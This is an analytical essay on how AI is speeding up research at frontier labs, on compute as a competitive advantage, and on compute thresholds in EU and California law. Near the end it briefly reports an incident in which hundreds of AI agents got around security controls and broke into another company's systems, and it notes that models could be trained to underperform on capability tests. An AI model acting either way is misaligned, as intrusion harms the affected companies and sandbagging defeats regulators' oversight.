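The assumption of constant cost is doubtful, as Tadepalli acknowledges. A developer gets more research compute by buying chips, which are in limited supply, or by taking them from training runs and customers. Suppose each doubling of research compute multiplies the cost of one more chip by 2^θ. A developer that buys chips until the next one costs as much as it adds, and always values software progress the same, will increase research compute by less than K. AI's share of the joint gain is then

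(0.55 + θ) / (1 + θ)

If the cost stays constant, θ is 0 and the share is 55%. If the cost doubles with every doubling of compute, θ is 1 and the share is 78%. Barlark reports Tadepalli's result that the share reaches 80% only if the cost rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling. The table applies such shares to METR's 80%.

| Assumption | AI | Research compute | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's main case | 44% | 36% | 20% |
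| Labour exponent of 0.3 | 24% | 56% | 20% |
| Labour exponent of 0.7 | 56% | 24% | 20% |
| Cost doubles with every doubling of compute | 62% | 18% | 20% |
| Developer makes a third of the ideal increase | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| No extra research compute | 80% | 0% | 20% |

The fifth row concerns the other assumption, that Anthropic could move its compute quickly. Tadepalli finds it implausible that a developer would be less than a third of the way to the best allocation after a year, because leading developers constantly reconsider how they use their chips. Anthropic also added capacity quickly in 2026, for example by taking over Colossus 1.

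But a company may not be able to get all the research compute it wants. Research compute was growing before AI sped up the researchers, and only growth beyond that trend can explain an acceleration. If Anthropic's total compute stayed on trend, the extra research compute had to come from other uses. Research and training already took about 70% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. If Anthropic started from a similar share, it could have raised its compute for research and training to at most 1.4 times its trend level, even with no chips left for customers. With a fourfold uplift in labour and 1.4 times the research compute, AI would get 67% of the total credit and compute would get 13%.

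Anthropic's total compute may have grown faster than before. Its spending grew about fourfold a year on average from 2023 to 2026, but an average doesn't show whether growth sped up after October 2025. So 44% is better read as a low estimate than as the most likely one, unless compute matters more than Greenblatt's main exponents imply. A quarterly record of Anthropic's research compute would resolve much of the uncertainty.

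The disagreement is also partly about how to assign credit. Suppose AI tools doubled Anthropic's labour and its research compute also doubled, so that software progress doubled. Progress would be 1.37 times as fast as originally with only the extra chips, and 1.46 times as fast with only the AI tools. But Anthropic might never have wanted the extra chips without the tools, and in that sense AI caused the whole increase. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have counted it this way.

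The choice matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. As Cotra describes it, overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the speedup must come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, but that is much less clear on Tadepalli's accounting. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

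### Will compute become the bottleneck?

Greenblatt's formula allows arbitrarily fast progress on a fixed number of chips, given enough labour, which can't be right if some questions need a large run to answer. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 1 in Greenblatt's formula. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input increasingly limits how much the other can contribute. When it is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

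The table shows how many times faster software progress becomes if research compute stays on its old trend and labour and compute have their starting weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

| Elasticity | Labour 4 times as fast | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 35.4 |

The three cases are too close at a fourfold uplift for any existing measurement to distinguish them reliably, but at a hundredfold uplift the highest is 16 times the lowest. Anthropic's experience so far is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if AI took over nearly all the research.

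Davidson (2026) draws much the same conclusion in *Updates from METR report*. If extra labour has already made progress about twice as fast without faster growth in compute, the strictest bottleneck views are wrong, because they imply that it would hardly have helped. But Davidson always found it more plausible that compute would become a bottleneck later, and the METR report doesn't rule this out. Progress might also slow without larger training runs if many improvements work only at large scale.

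Davidson's argument assumes that compute growth did not speed up, which Tadepalli questions. With an elasticity of 0.5 and compute on trend, software progress could never be more than 2.2 times as fast, and overall progress could never be more than 1.8 times as fast. METR's central estimate is slightly above that limit. But if Anthropic added research compute faster than before, the limit would be higher, and the estimate would no longer be evidence against even a fairly tight bottleneck.

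METR found no significant bottleneck in experiment compute for the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted the details. Tadepalli takes the finding to mean that Anthropic can get more research compute. METR may instead have meant that Anthropic can do without more, and only the unredacted version could settle which.

Published estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute are inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their basic model, the elasticity was above 1, meaning that labour and compute were substitutes. It fell below 1 when they measured research compute relative to the size of the leading models, on the view that useful experiments have to be close to that size. Which estimate is right depends on whether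 a developer can learn what it needs from small runs, and four companies over ten years provide too little data to decide that.

Better researchers can save compute by finding errors before a run starts, stopping hopeless runs early and designing small tests that give fewer false positives. In the example with 100 ideas, better tests alone saved more than a third of the compute. These savings are limited because even a perfect test of an idea takes some compute.

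AI labour also needs chips. A human researcher can think for a day without using any, while thousands of coding agents can occupy a large part of a cluster. Emberson estimates that OpenAI's use of agents doubles roughly every month, which would mean about a 4,000-fold increase if it continued for a year. That growth can't last. Well before a 4,000-fold increase, a developer would have to choose between running more agents and running more of the experiments they propose.

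### Google DeepMind's mixed reports

Google DeepMind has large computing resources and uses AI heavily, but it reported a different result from Anthropic's. In October, the company said it saw no significant speedup in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more compute and greater investment by the organisation.

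This is a reason not to infer research speed from the share of code that AI writes. If coding was not what held research back, automating it would change little, as in the example with three-day runs. But a steady capability index doesn't prove that AI contributed nothing, because AI assistance might have prevented a slowdown if ideas were getting harder to find.

A month later, however, the company's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. He said this in an interview reported by The News International (2026) in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The two statements can both be true, since AI could have become a major source of progress while overall progress stayed on trend. The situation may also have changed between the period the October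 report covered and the interview. The October report is better evidence of research speed because it describes a measured trend, while the interview gives no comparable figure.

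## Does faster experimentation decide which developer leads?

If chips speed up research, the developer with the most chips for experiments should take the lead and keep it. More chips let it run more experiments and find better training methods. Those methods produce better models, which bring in more revenue to spend on more chips. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes revenue that pays for compute as keeping a "flywheel" going.

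By Greenblatt's formula for labour and compute, a developer with twice its rival's research compute and equally good staff would achieve in a year what takes the rival 16 months.

The link between revenue and chips is the easiest to document. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), Anthropic's revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion a year during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. OpenAI's rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year. Josh You of Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year, about 60% of its July revenue rate. That spending has grown about fourfold a year, much more slowly than revenue. Chips and data centres take time to build, so a developer can't turn a sudden rise in revenue into computing power straight away.

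### Where the cycle can break

A leading developer's methods can leak to rivals when researchers change employers, when companies publish some of their results, or when rivals train on the leading model's outputs. If every method reached rivals six months after its discovery, they would never be more than six months behind, however many chips the leader had. Amodei (2026) acknowledges a related effect in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

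Returns to compute also diminish. In Greenblatt's formula, a developer that only added chips would need 4.7 times as many to double its speed. Choosing experiments poorly can waste an advantage of that size. In the earlier example with 100 ideas, a better small-scale test was worth as much as 60% more compute, so a team with good judgement could match one with many more chips.

Finally, customers pay for a developer's chips, but serving those customers leaves less compute for research. Suppose one developer has 2 units of compute and uses 70% of it to serve customers, while another has 1 unit and uses 30%. The larger developer then has 0.6 units left for research and the smaller one has 0.7.

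### Five developers compared

A proper test would compare research compute, but the leading developers don't publish those figures regularly. The nearest substitute is total compute used. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines this as compute for research and development plus compute for running models, whoever owns the chips. Epoch AI estimates it from disclosures of power capacity, financial filings, outside analysts' figures and its own work on data centres.

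Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Anthropic probably had over 1 million, and OpenAI had significantly more than Anthropic. The xAI figure in the table below is the sum of Epoch AI's estimates for the company's two Memphis sites around the turn of the year.

Google and Meta are harder to compare with the other developers. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total. But Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* notes that Google rents out many of them and uses others for its own services, so Google DeepMind has only part of that total. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's total, which leaves roughly 1.7 million for Meta. The capability scores are the best that Epoch AI lists for each developer up to December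 2025.

| Developer | Compute at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents | Best model | ECI (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | unknown part of Google's 5 million | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 (151.5–158.4) |
| OpenAI | more than Anthropic, probably under 2.5 million | GPT-5.2 | 152.0 (149.0–157.0) |
| Anthropic | probably over 1 million | Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 (146.6–152.6) |
| xAI | about 0.55 million | Grok 4 | 147.4 (144.6–150.0) |
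| Meta | unknown part of about 1.7 million | Llama 4 Maverick | 132.7 (122.8–134.7) |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rank in the same order on compute and capability, as expected if the argument is right, but three developers would match that order by chance one time in six. Their score ranges also overlap, so their order on capability is uncertain. Meta fits this pattern poorly. If its AI laboratory could use just a third of the company's chips, it had about as many as xAI, but its best model scored almost 15 points lower.

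Even if developers with more compute had better models, that wouldn't show which caused the other, because a developer with good models can afford more chips. At Anthropic, better models seem to have come before the money for chips. Its capability scores began to rise faster around October 2025, when it had far less compute than OpenAI and before most of its revenue growth. By June 2026, its Claude Fable 5 was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro on the ECI. The cycle in which better models bring in money for more chips may have helped Anthropic stay near the front, but Anthropic didn't get there through a lead in total compute.

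Comparing five developers at one date can rule out only the simplest version of the argument, that a company that owns more chips always has a better model. The comparison can't show whether research compute gives a moderate advantage, because a difference of two or three ECI points is within the error of the scores.

### xAI: many chips, no lasting lead

xAI looks like the clearest case against the argument. By its own account, it built the first Colossus in 122 days, and its parent company SpaceX now owns Colossus 2, the largest operating data centre. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026), however, Musk said on November 10 that the unreleased Grok 4.8 would fall short of Claude Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece. He predicted that its successor, Grok 5, could overtake Opus 5.5 within months.

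Earlier results support the argument better. In December 2024, xAI's Grok-2 scored 130.4 on Epoch AI's ECI, 12 points behind OpenAI's o1. In July 2025, after xAI had expanded Colossus to 200,000 chips, Grok 4 came within about one point of the best model then available. A large cluster apparently helped xAI catch up very quickly, though inefficiently if Ho and colleagues are right that GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later with a fifth of the training compute.

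xAI's position in 2026 is harder to interpret because it doesn't use all the chips its parent owns. Anthropic has used the whole of Colossus 1 since May and part of Colossus 2 as well, so some of the compute behind Claude may come from xAI's own buildings. A developer with a long queue of promising experiments would hardly rent so many chips to a rival. Perhaps something other than chips was holding xAI back, though SpaceX may simply have wanted the income.

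Musk attributes the slow development of Grok 4.8 partly to a software problem. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that xAI used C and C++ to rewrite its systems for reinforcement learning and for running models, and extensively revised its fine-tuning examples. More chips wouldn't have sped up that work much.

The gap may also be smaller than Musk's remark suggests. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026) reports that in August the two models tied at 59 points on an index of multi-step tasks and tool use from the firm Artificial Analysis. That is only one index, and Musk was comparing a later pair of models, one of which was still in training. Building very large clusters quickly seems to have brought xAI close to the other leading developers but not clearly ahead of them.

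### The Chinese lag is shorter than the compute gap

Chinese developers are a second test case, since they have had much less compute for years. Epoch AI compared the ten models with the most training compute at any given time in China with the ten elsewhere, including only models that work with language. In data up to January 2025, compute had grown 2.9-fold a year in China since late 2021 and 4.8-fold a year elsewhere. At its own growth rate, China would have needed two years to reach the level already reached elsewhere, which implies a gap of about 8.4-fold. A different fit to the same data gives one and a half years and a 6.5-fold gap.

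If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, 8.4 times as much compute is equivalent to about 14 months of algorithmic progress. The lag in capability was much shorter by then. The table compares each of four strong Chinese models from Epoch AI's list with the first model from outside China that scored at least as high.

| Chinese model | Released | ECI | First matched or beaten by | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
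| Yi-34B | November 2023 | 117.5 | GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 20 months |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 125.5 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 14 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.3 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 145.3 | o3, April 2025 | 3 months |

The early lags could be wrong by many months, because the range for GPT-4 alone is 18 points wide. The lag also depends on when you measure it. No Chinese model on the list scored noticeably higher than Qwen3-235B Thinking in the rest of 2025, so at the end of December the best Chinese model was still at the level of o3, which was released in April, more than eight months earlier.

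Even so, the lag shrank, although the argument implies it should have grown. The United States has roughly seven times as much AI computing power as China. If both countries had equal labour and used the same share of their chips for research, Greenblatt's formula implies that methods would improve 2.4 times as fast in the United States. Chinese developers would then fall about seven months further behind each year if they had to discover everything for themselves.

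Leaking and copying are the most likely reasons they didn't, and a follower can skip the leader's failed experiments. DeepSeek-R1 also came out when reinforcement learning for reasoning was new and needed little compute, so catching up was unusually easy. Some of the gain may come from heavier tuning to benchmarks, in which case the scores understate the true lag.

However, none of the Chinese models on the list had the top score when it came out. Copying can bring a developer close to the leader, but it can't supply a method that the leader hasn't found. The Chinese case is therefore strong evidence that a compute advantage doesn't grow into an unbeatable lead, but much weaker evidence that compute is unimportant for the leading developer.

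### Why developers keep their figures secret

Developers act as though their methods are valuable and would spread if anyone described them. When Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's assessment, it told METR it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found it hard to describe some of the redactions without revealing what they covered.

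Published figures can also help a rival, even if they don't explain a method. Anyone can test a released model, so a rival that learns its training compute can work out how efficient the training was. Suppose a company needs 3 × 10^26 FLOP to match a Claude model and then hears that Anthropic used less than 10^26. It now knows that a method at least three times as efficient exists, and it may look for that method instead of buying more chips. Loss values for unreleased models reveal even more, because they show what a competitor is about to release. Pachocki accepted this disadvantage for OpenAI's loss data because he considered shared safety measures more urgent.

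Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that companies could publish each model's training compute right away, since they already know the numbers. Protecting competitive secrets is a good reason to hide experimental results, but a weaker reason to hide the total compute used to train a model already on sale. A company may also have other motives, such as hiding from investors that it spent far more than a rival on a similar model.

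Secrecy also makes the main argument hard to test. Outsiders can't see how much research compute each developer has or how quickly its methods spread to other developers, and the size of any lead depends on both.

### What would a delayed training run cost?

Anthropic is delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, while smaller experiments continue. Amodei announced the delay on November 30, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. If progress depends mainly on large pretraining runs, the delay should set Anthropic back by most of those six weeks, but by much less if progress depends mainly on experiments.

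Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate a median delay of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities. In the version of the model that the group published in December 2025, capability depends on effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency improves with experiments, coding labour and researchers' skill at choosing what to try, and better AI increases both the coding labour and the skill. The delay estimate assumes that research continues.

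A simple calculation helps explain how a six-week delay can set Anthropic back only a few days. If the delay put all later growth in training compute back by six weeks, Anthropic would lose about 20 days of progress, assuming that compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold. But when it starts the run in January, Anthropic can use any chips and methods it has gained during the delay. The lasting loss is that its researchers start using the next model six weeks later. If that model would make research 6% faster, the loss is about two and a half days. The 6% is an illustration and not one of the group's assumptions.

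Repeated delays have a larger effect. Amodei has also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training. Lifland estimates that following this rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggests for legislation, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. For these longer waits, the group generously assumed a start in January 2027 and a new wait after every small improvement to a model. Lifland describes both results as medians of wide distributions.

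Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that there will be six more generations of Claude. The waits would then delay Anthropic by only 12 weeks in total, even if it did no research during them.

The pretraining delay may be longer than two to three days. Lifland believes the model slightly underestimates it. Some improvements show up only in large runs, so six more weeks of small experiments may be a poor substitute for a full run. The next model might also be a much better research assistant than the current one. If it made research 30% faster, getting it six weeks late would delay research by about ten days. On the other hand, if another developer reaches dangerous capabilities first, Anthropic's delay may not postpone those capabilities at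 all.

The estimate can't show that experiments set the pace, because the model assumes that research continues to improve methods during the delay. Anthropic's results in 2027 will be better evidence, but they may not settle the question. At the pace of its 2026 models, six weeks of progress adds roughly three to five points on Anthropic's capability index. The ECI scores of leading models are uncertain by about three points either way. If Anthropic's index has similar errors, losing the full six weeks might be barely detectable, and losing three days would not be.

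## How well do forecasts and laws based on compute work?

The EU and California impose safety duties on developers who train models with more than a fixed amount of compute. The number of models covered depends on how fast training runs grow, and two groups tried to forecast that number in spring 2025.

### Forecasting how many models will cross a threshold

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, first projected that the total compute used for AI worldwide would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of 6.3-fold growth, based on the history of published models, and 3.4-fold growth, based on an analysis of chip supply. They gave the chip-supply estimate three times the weight of the other. They then assumed that 40% of the total would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years.

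Kumar and Manning divided this training compute among models using a pattern in the data for 2017 to 2023, in which models of a given size received roughly ten times as much compute in total as models a tenth of that size. The largest model of a year used anywhere from 5% to 50% of the total. They drew models at random until they had used up the compute, then counted how many were above each threshold.

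A simplified version of this method fits in one line. If the year's largest model uses M FLOP, and that is a share s of the compute spent on all released models, then

models above a threshold T ≈ ln(M / T) / s

If the share is 15%, about 15 models a year are within a factor of ten of the largest one, however large it is. Kumar and Manning's full model gives a median of 14 to 16. The number of models above a fixed threshold T rises each year because M grows.

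Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the largest training run instead. It projects that run's compute by multiplying the money invested in the cluster by the chips' performance per dollar and the length of the run, which gives growth of 4.6-fold a year. It then assumes that the compute of other notable models will be spread below the largest as it was in the past. Epoch AI counts training runs, not releases, so DeepSeek-V3 and the R1 model built on it count as one.

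| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 FLOP | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 FLOP | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2027 | about 30 | 10–80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 FLOP | 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals, while Epoch AI's come from a conservative and an aggressive scenario. When Kumar and Manning wrote, there were about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26.

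### How the forecasts have done

Nobody outside the companies can check these forecasts exactly, because developers keep most of the figures secret. Epoch AI expected about 10 runs above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and 30 a year later, so 2026 should have added about 20. Most of Anthropic's models that year used less than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the exceptions are Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5, and guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more training. Anthropic may therefore have added only two or so distinct runs, and its competitors would have to add about 18 to meet the forecast. That is possible if they train less efficiently, but the total seems more likely to fall between Epoch AI's conservative scenario and its central forecast than above the central forecast.

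Kumar and Manning's 40% share for released models also looks doubtful. Five training runs of 10^26 FLOP each would cost less than 2% of what Anthropic spends each year on compute and infrastructure. If the share has fallen this far at other developers too, the forecast is too high.

Errors in the compute estimates for individual models make even a careful count of models above a threshold unreliable, and they don't cancel out. Suppose ten models used 7 × 10^25 FLOP each and three used 2 × 10^26, so the true count above 10^26 is three. If each estimate has an independent error from Epoch AI's Likely band (90% within a factor of ten), about four of the smaller models will appear above the threshold and one of the larger ones will appear below it, so the expected count is six, twice the true number. Random errors inflate the count whenever more models are just below the threshold than just above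 it, which is common near the frontier.

Errors that all the estimates share can matter just as much. With the share still at 15%, the simplified formula gives 17 models above 10^26 FLOP if the year's largest run used 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP (Nesov's old estimate for Claude Mythos 5), but only 7 if it used 3 × 10^26 (Nesov's newer estimate for Claude Fable 5). Nesov has also cut the forecast for the model that Anthropic will start pretraining in January, from 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic to about 1.5 × 10^27 in 16-bit.

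Forecasting capability from compute is harder still. The LessWrong post that compared compute with METR's time horizons found that a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a time horizon about five times as long. By that rule, if training compute grows fivefold a year, the time horizon should roughly triple each year. The time horizon rose 2.45-fold from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, which should have taken 3.6 times as much compute and almost ten months. But Anthropic released the two models within a few months of each other, much sooner than the rule predicts, and Nesov estimates that all the Opus 4 models used about the same pretraining compute. A single pair of models is weak evidence, but one would expect progress to be faster than the forecast if better methods and reinforcement learning produced most of the gain.

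### Why lawmakers chose compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that training compute is the best measure available to a regulator that wants to act before a model is released. A developer can estimate it before training starts and calculate it easily afterwards. A cloud provider can confirm roughly how much a customer used without learning how the model works. Training cost also rises with compute, so a threshold exempts small developers, although renting the chips for 10^25 FLOP costs only about $14 million.

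They also think a compute threshold is hard to evade, because a developer that trains with less compute to stay below it will usually get a weaker model. This is true for a given training method, but methods differ a lot between developers.

Larger training runs are harder to hide. A cluster of 25,000 H100s needs almost four months to perform 10^26 FLOP. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3 could perform 10^25 FLOP in under five months. They would need about 3 MW, far less than the sites that analysts find with satellites use. backslashN therefore sees Anthropic's disclosure as bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. Nesov replies that whether it is bad news depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities turn out to need.

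### What the thresholds trigger

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The EU can raise or lower this threshold. According to Heim and Koessler, the provider of a model above it must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025.

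California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains one must report critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

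An earlier version of SB 53 also covered some models below the compute threshold, but legislators dropped that provision, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. They also dropped a provision that let the attorney general change which developers the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and send recommendations to the legislature, starting by January 1, 2027. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law applies to them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria all favour keeping some form of compute threshold.

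California officials proposed much larger changes at the end of 2026. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended mandatory standards, independent oversight and powers to shut down dangerous models. On December 7, legislators introduced AB 1, which would lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The bill would also replace the revenue test with a spending test, so that the strictest duties would apply to developers spending over $100 million a year on frontier research and development, according to the summary in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Bauer-Kahan, 2026). Those developers would have to accept state-assigned evaluators inside the company.

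AB 1 is only a bill, and federal law could override parts of it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a draft bill in Congress would block state laws on AI model development for three years.

### A first filter

Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute to decide which models to examine. A model above a compute threshold should trigger notification, testing and a risk assessment. The results, rather than compute, should then determine which safeguards the model needs, because compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They would allow precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, provided the regulator can remove them if they prove unnecessary.

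This division makes sense because flagging a harmless model by mistake does less damage when compute is only a filter. The developer pays for some unnecessary tests. If a regulator also used compute to set safeguards, the same mistake could keep a useful model off the market. But a filter also has to catch the dangerous models, since nobody is obliged to test the ones it misses.

Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pretraining compute has held up less well. They gave it partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining and, with one exception, at most about 14% in the cases they knew of. Reinforcement learning already exceeded that share for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, and developers have greatly expanded this stage since. Under a rule that counted only pretraining, a developer could stay below the threshold by training a smaller base model and using more compute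 for reinforcement learning. California's definition prevents this by counting reinforcement learning compute too.

### Epoch AI's objections, and some replies

In their joint article with Google DeepMind writers, Epoch AI's authors give three reasons why compute is becoming a worse basis for policy.

Some uses of compute add far more capability than others, so a plain total can understate what a model such as OpenAI's o1 can do after reasoning training. Lowering a law's compute threshold from time to time would deal with steady progress in pretraining methods, but Epoch AI doubts that it would be enough when the training process itself keeps changing. No simple weighting solves the problem, because nobody knows how much capability a unit of each kind of compute adds.

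The totals also leave out the compute developers use to train teacher models, generate synthetic text and build reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic data took about 25% as much compute as pretraining. An extra 25% rarely changes which side of a threshold a model is on, but a teacher model's training run can add far more. A regulator can fix part of this by changing the counting rule, and the EU already counts the compute used to generate synthetic data.

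A model's capabilities also depend on its tools and on how long it is allowed to reason. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a model much better at programming without further training. This is a problem for any assessment made before release, whether it is based on training compute or on a capability test run with the wrong tools.

Epoch AI doesn't conclude that compute thresholds are useless. Developers allocate compute before training, auditors can check it afterwards, and the figures are comparable between companies. A threshold also only has to identify the models that deserve scrutiny, not rank them. However, Anthropic's disclosure makes the compute of a single training run less reliable even for identifying those models.

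### McCandlish's case against 10^26

According to IT之家, McCandlish argued from the disclosure that a legal cutoff of 10^26 FLOP misses some capable models, and that regulators should also look at what models can do and how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* that the company also called that month for governments to have the power to block risky models.

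The argument is convincing on its main point. If some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were below SB 53's compute threshold, the law's definition no longer reliably identifies frontier models. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, which makes the proposal look less self-serving.

McCandlish's example is weaker. He said that reliance on the compute threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. In that incident, hundreds of AI agents got around security controls and broke into another company's systems. Bauer-Kahan says only that it is unclear whether the incident met the threshold for reporting. AB 1 would widen the definition of a reportable incident as well as lower the compute threshold. This suggests that the definition was at least part of the problem, so a lower compute threshold alone might not have brought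 the incident under the rules.

### Comparing the repairs

**Lower thresholds.** The simplest change is to cut the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies that this would only about double the number of models above the threshold in 2028. But the lower threshold would also become outdated. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, developers will need only 10^25 FLOP by early 2028 to achieve what takes 10^26 today.

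The easiest way to evade a lower threshold is distillation. A developer could train a large teacher model, keep it in-house and release a student model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Under California's current wording, training a teacher above the threshold would still make the company a frontier developer, but the student might not count as a frontier model. The developer could also use someone else's teacher.

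A threshold that moves with the largest training run would keep the number of covered models steady. But if the largest run used 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, a threshold at a tenth of that would exempt the same Claude models as the current threshold. One developer's very large run could also raise the threshold above all its competitors' runs.

**Thresholds on the developer.** AB 1's spending test doesn't depend on how efficiently a company trains. Anthropic's spending is far above $100 million, however little compute each model takes. The test also covers well-funded start-ups with no revenue, which are not subject to SB 53's strictest duties. But it doesn't identify which of a company's models a regulator should examine, and it misses small teams that copy a leading model cheaply.

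Companies could evade a law based on compute by moving research to an affiliate, renting chips from a partner below the market price or relabelling the work. Generating practice attempts for reinforcement learning uses the same chips and software as answering customers, so an auditor would need detailed logs to tell them apart.

Another December bill, SB 27, would limit the share of compute that a developer may use for AI research and development, according to Mowshowitz. Under a hypothetical 30% cap, a company with 1 million chips could use 300,000 for research. If it bought another million to serve customers, it could use 600,000 for research. A cap on the share therefore limits research much less at a company that is growing quickly, unless the state also limits the total or the pace of progress. Mowshowitz says the bill might allow the state to do that.

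Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators care about, and they would identify a capable model even if efficient training kept its compute low. Heim and Koessler object that these tests are hard to do well and come too late to serve as a first filter. Limits on pretraining loss can be applied earlier, but Kaplan considers them easy to game.

A developer could pass a capability test by submitting an early checkpoint, withholding tools or training the model to do badly on dangerous tasks. Poor test conditions can also lower a model's score, even when nobody intends to deceive, as GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate. AB 1 proposes placing evaluators inside the company, where they could choose the checkpoint and the tools themselves, but there won't be enough evaluators to examine every model. A low compute threshold combined with a spending test is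 a reasonable way to decide where to send them, as long as regulators can also order tests of a model that falls below both.
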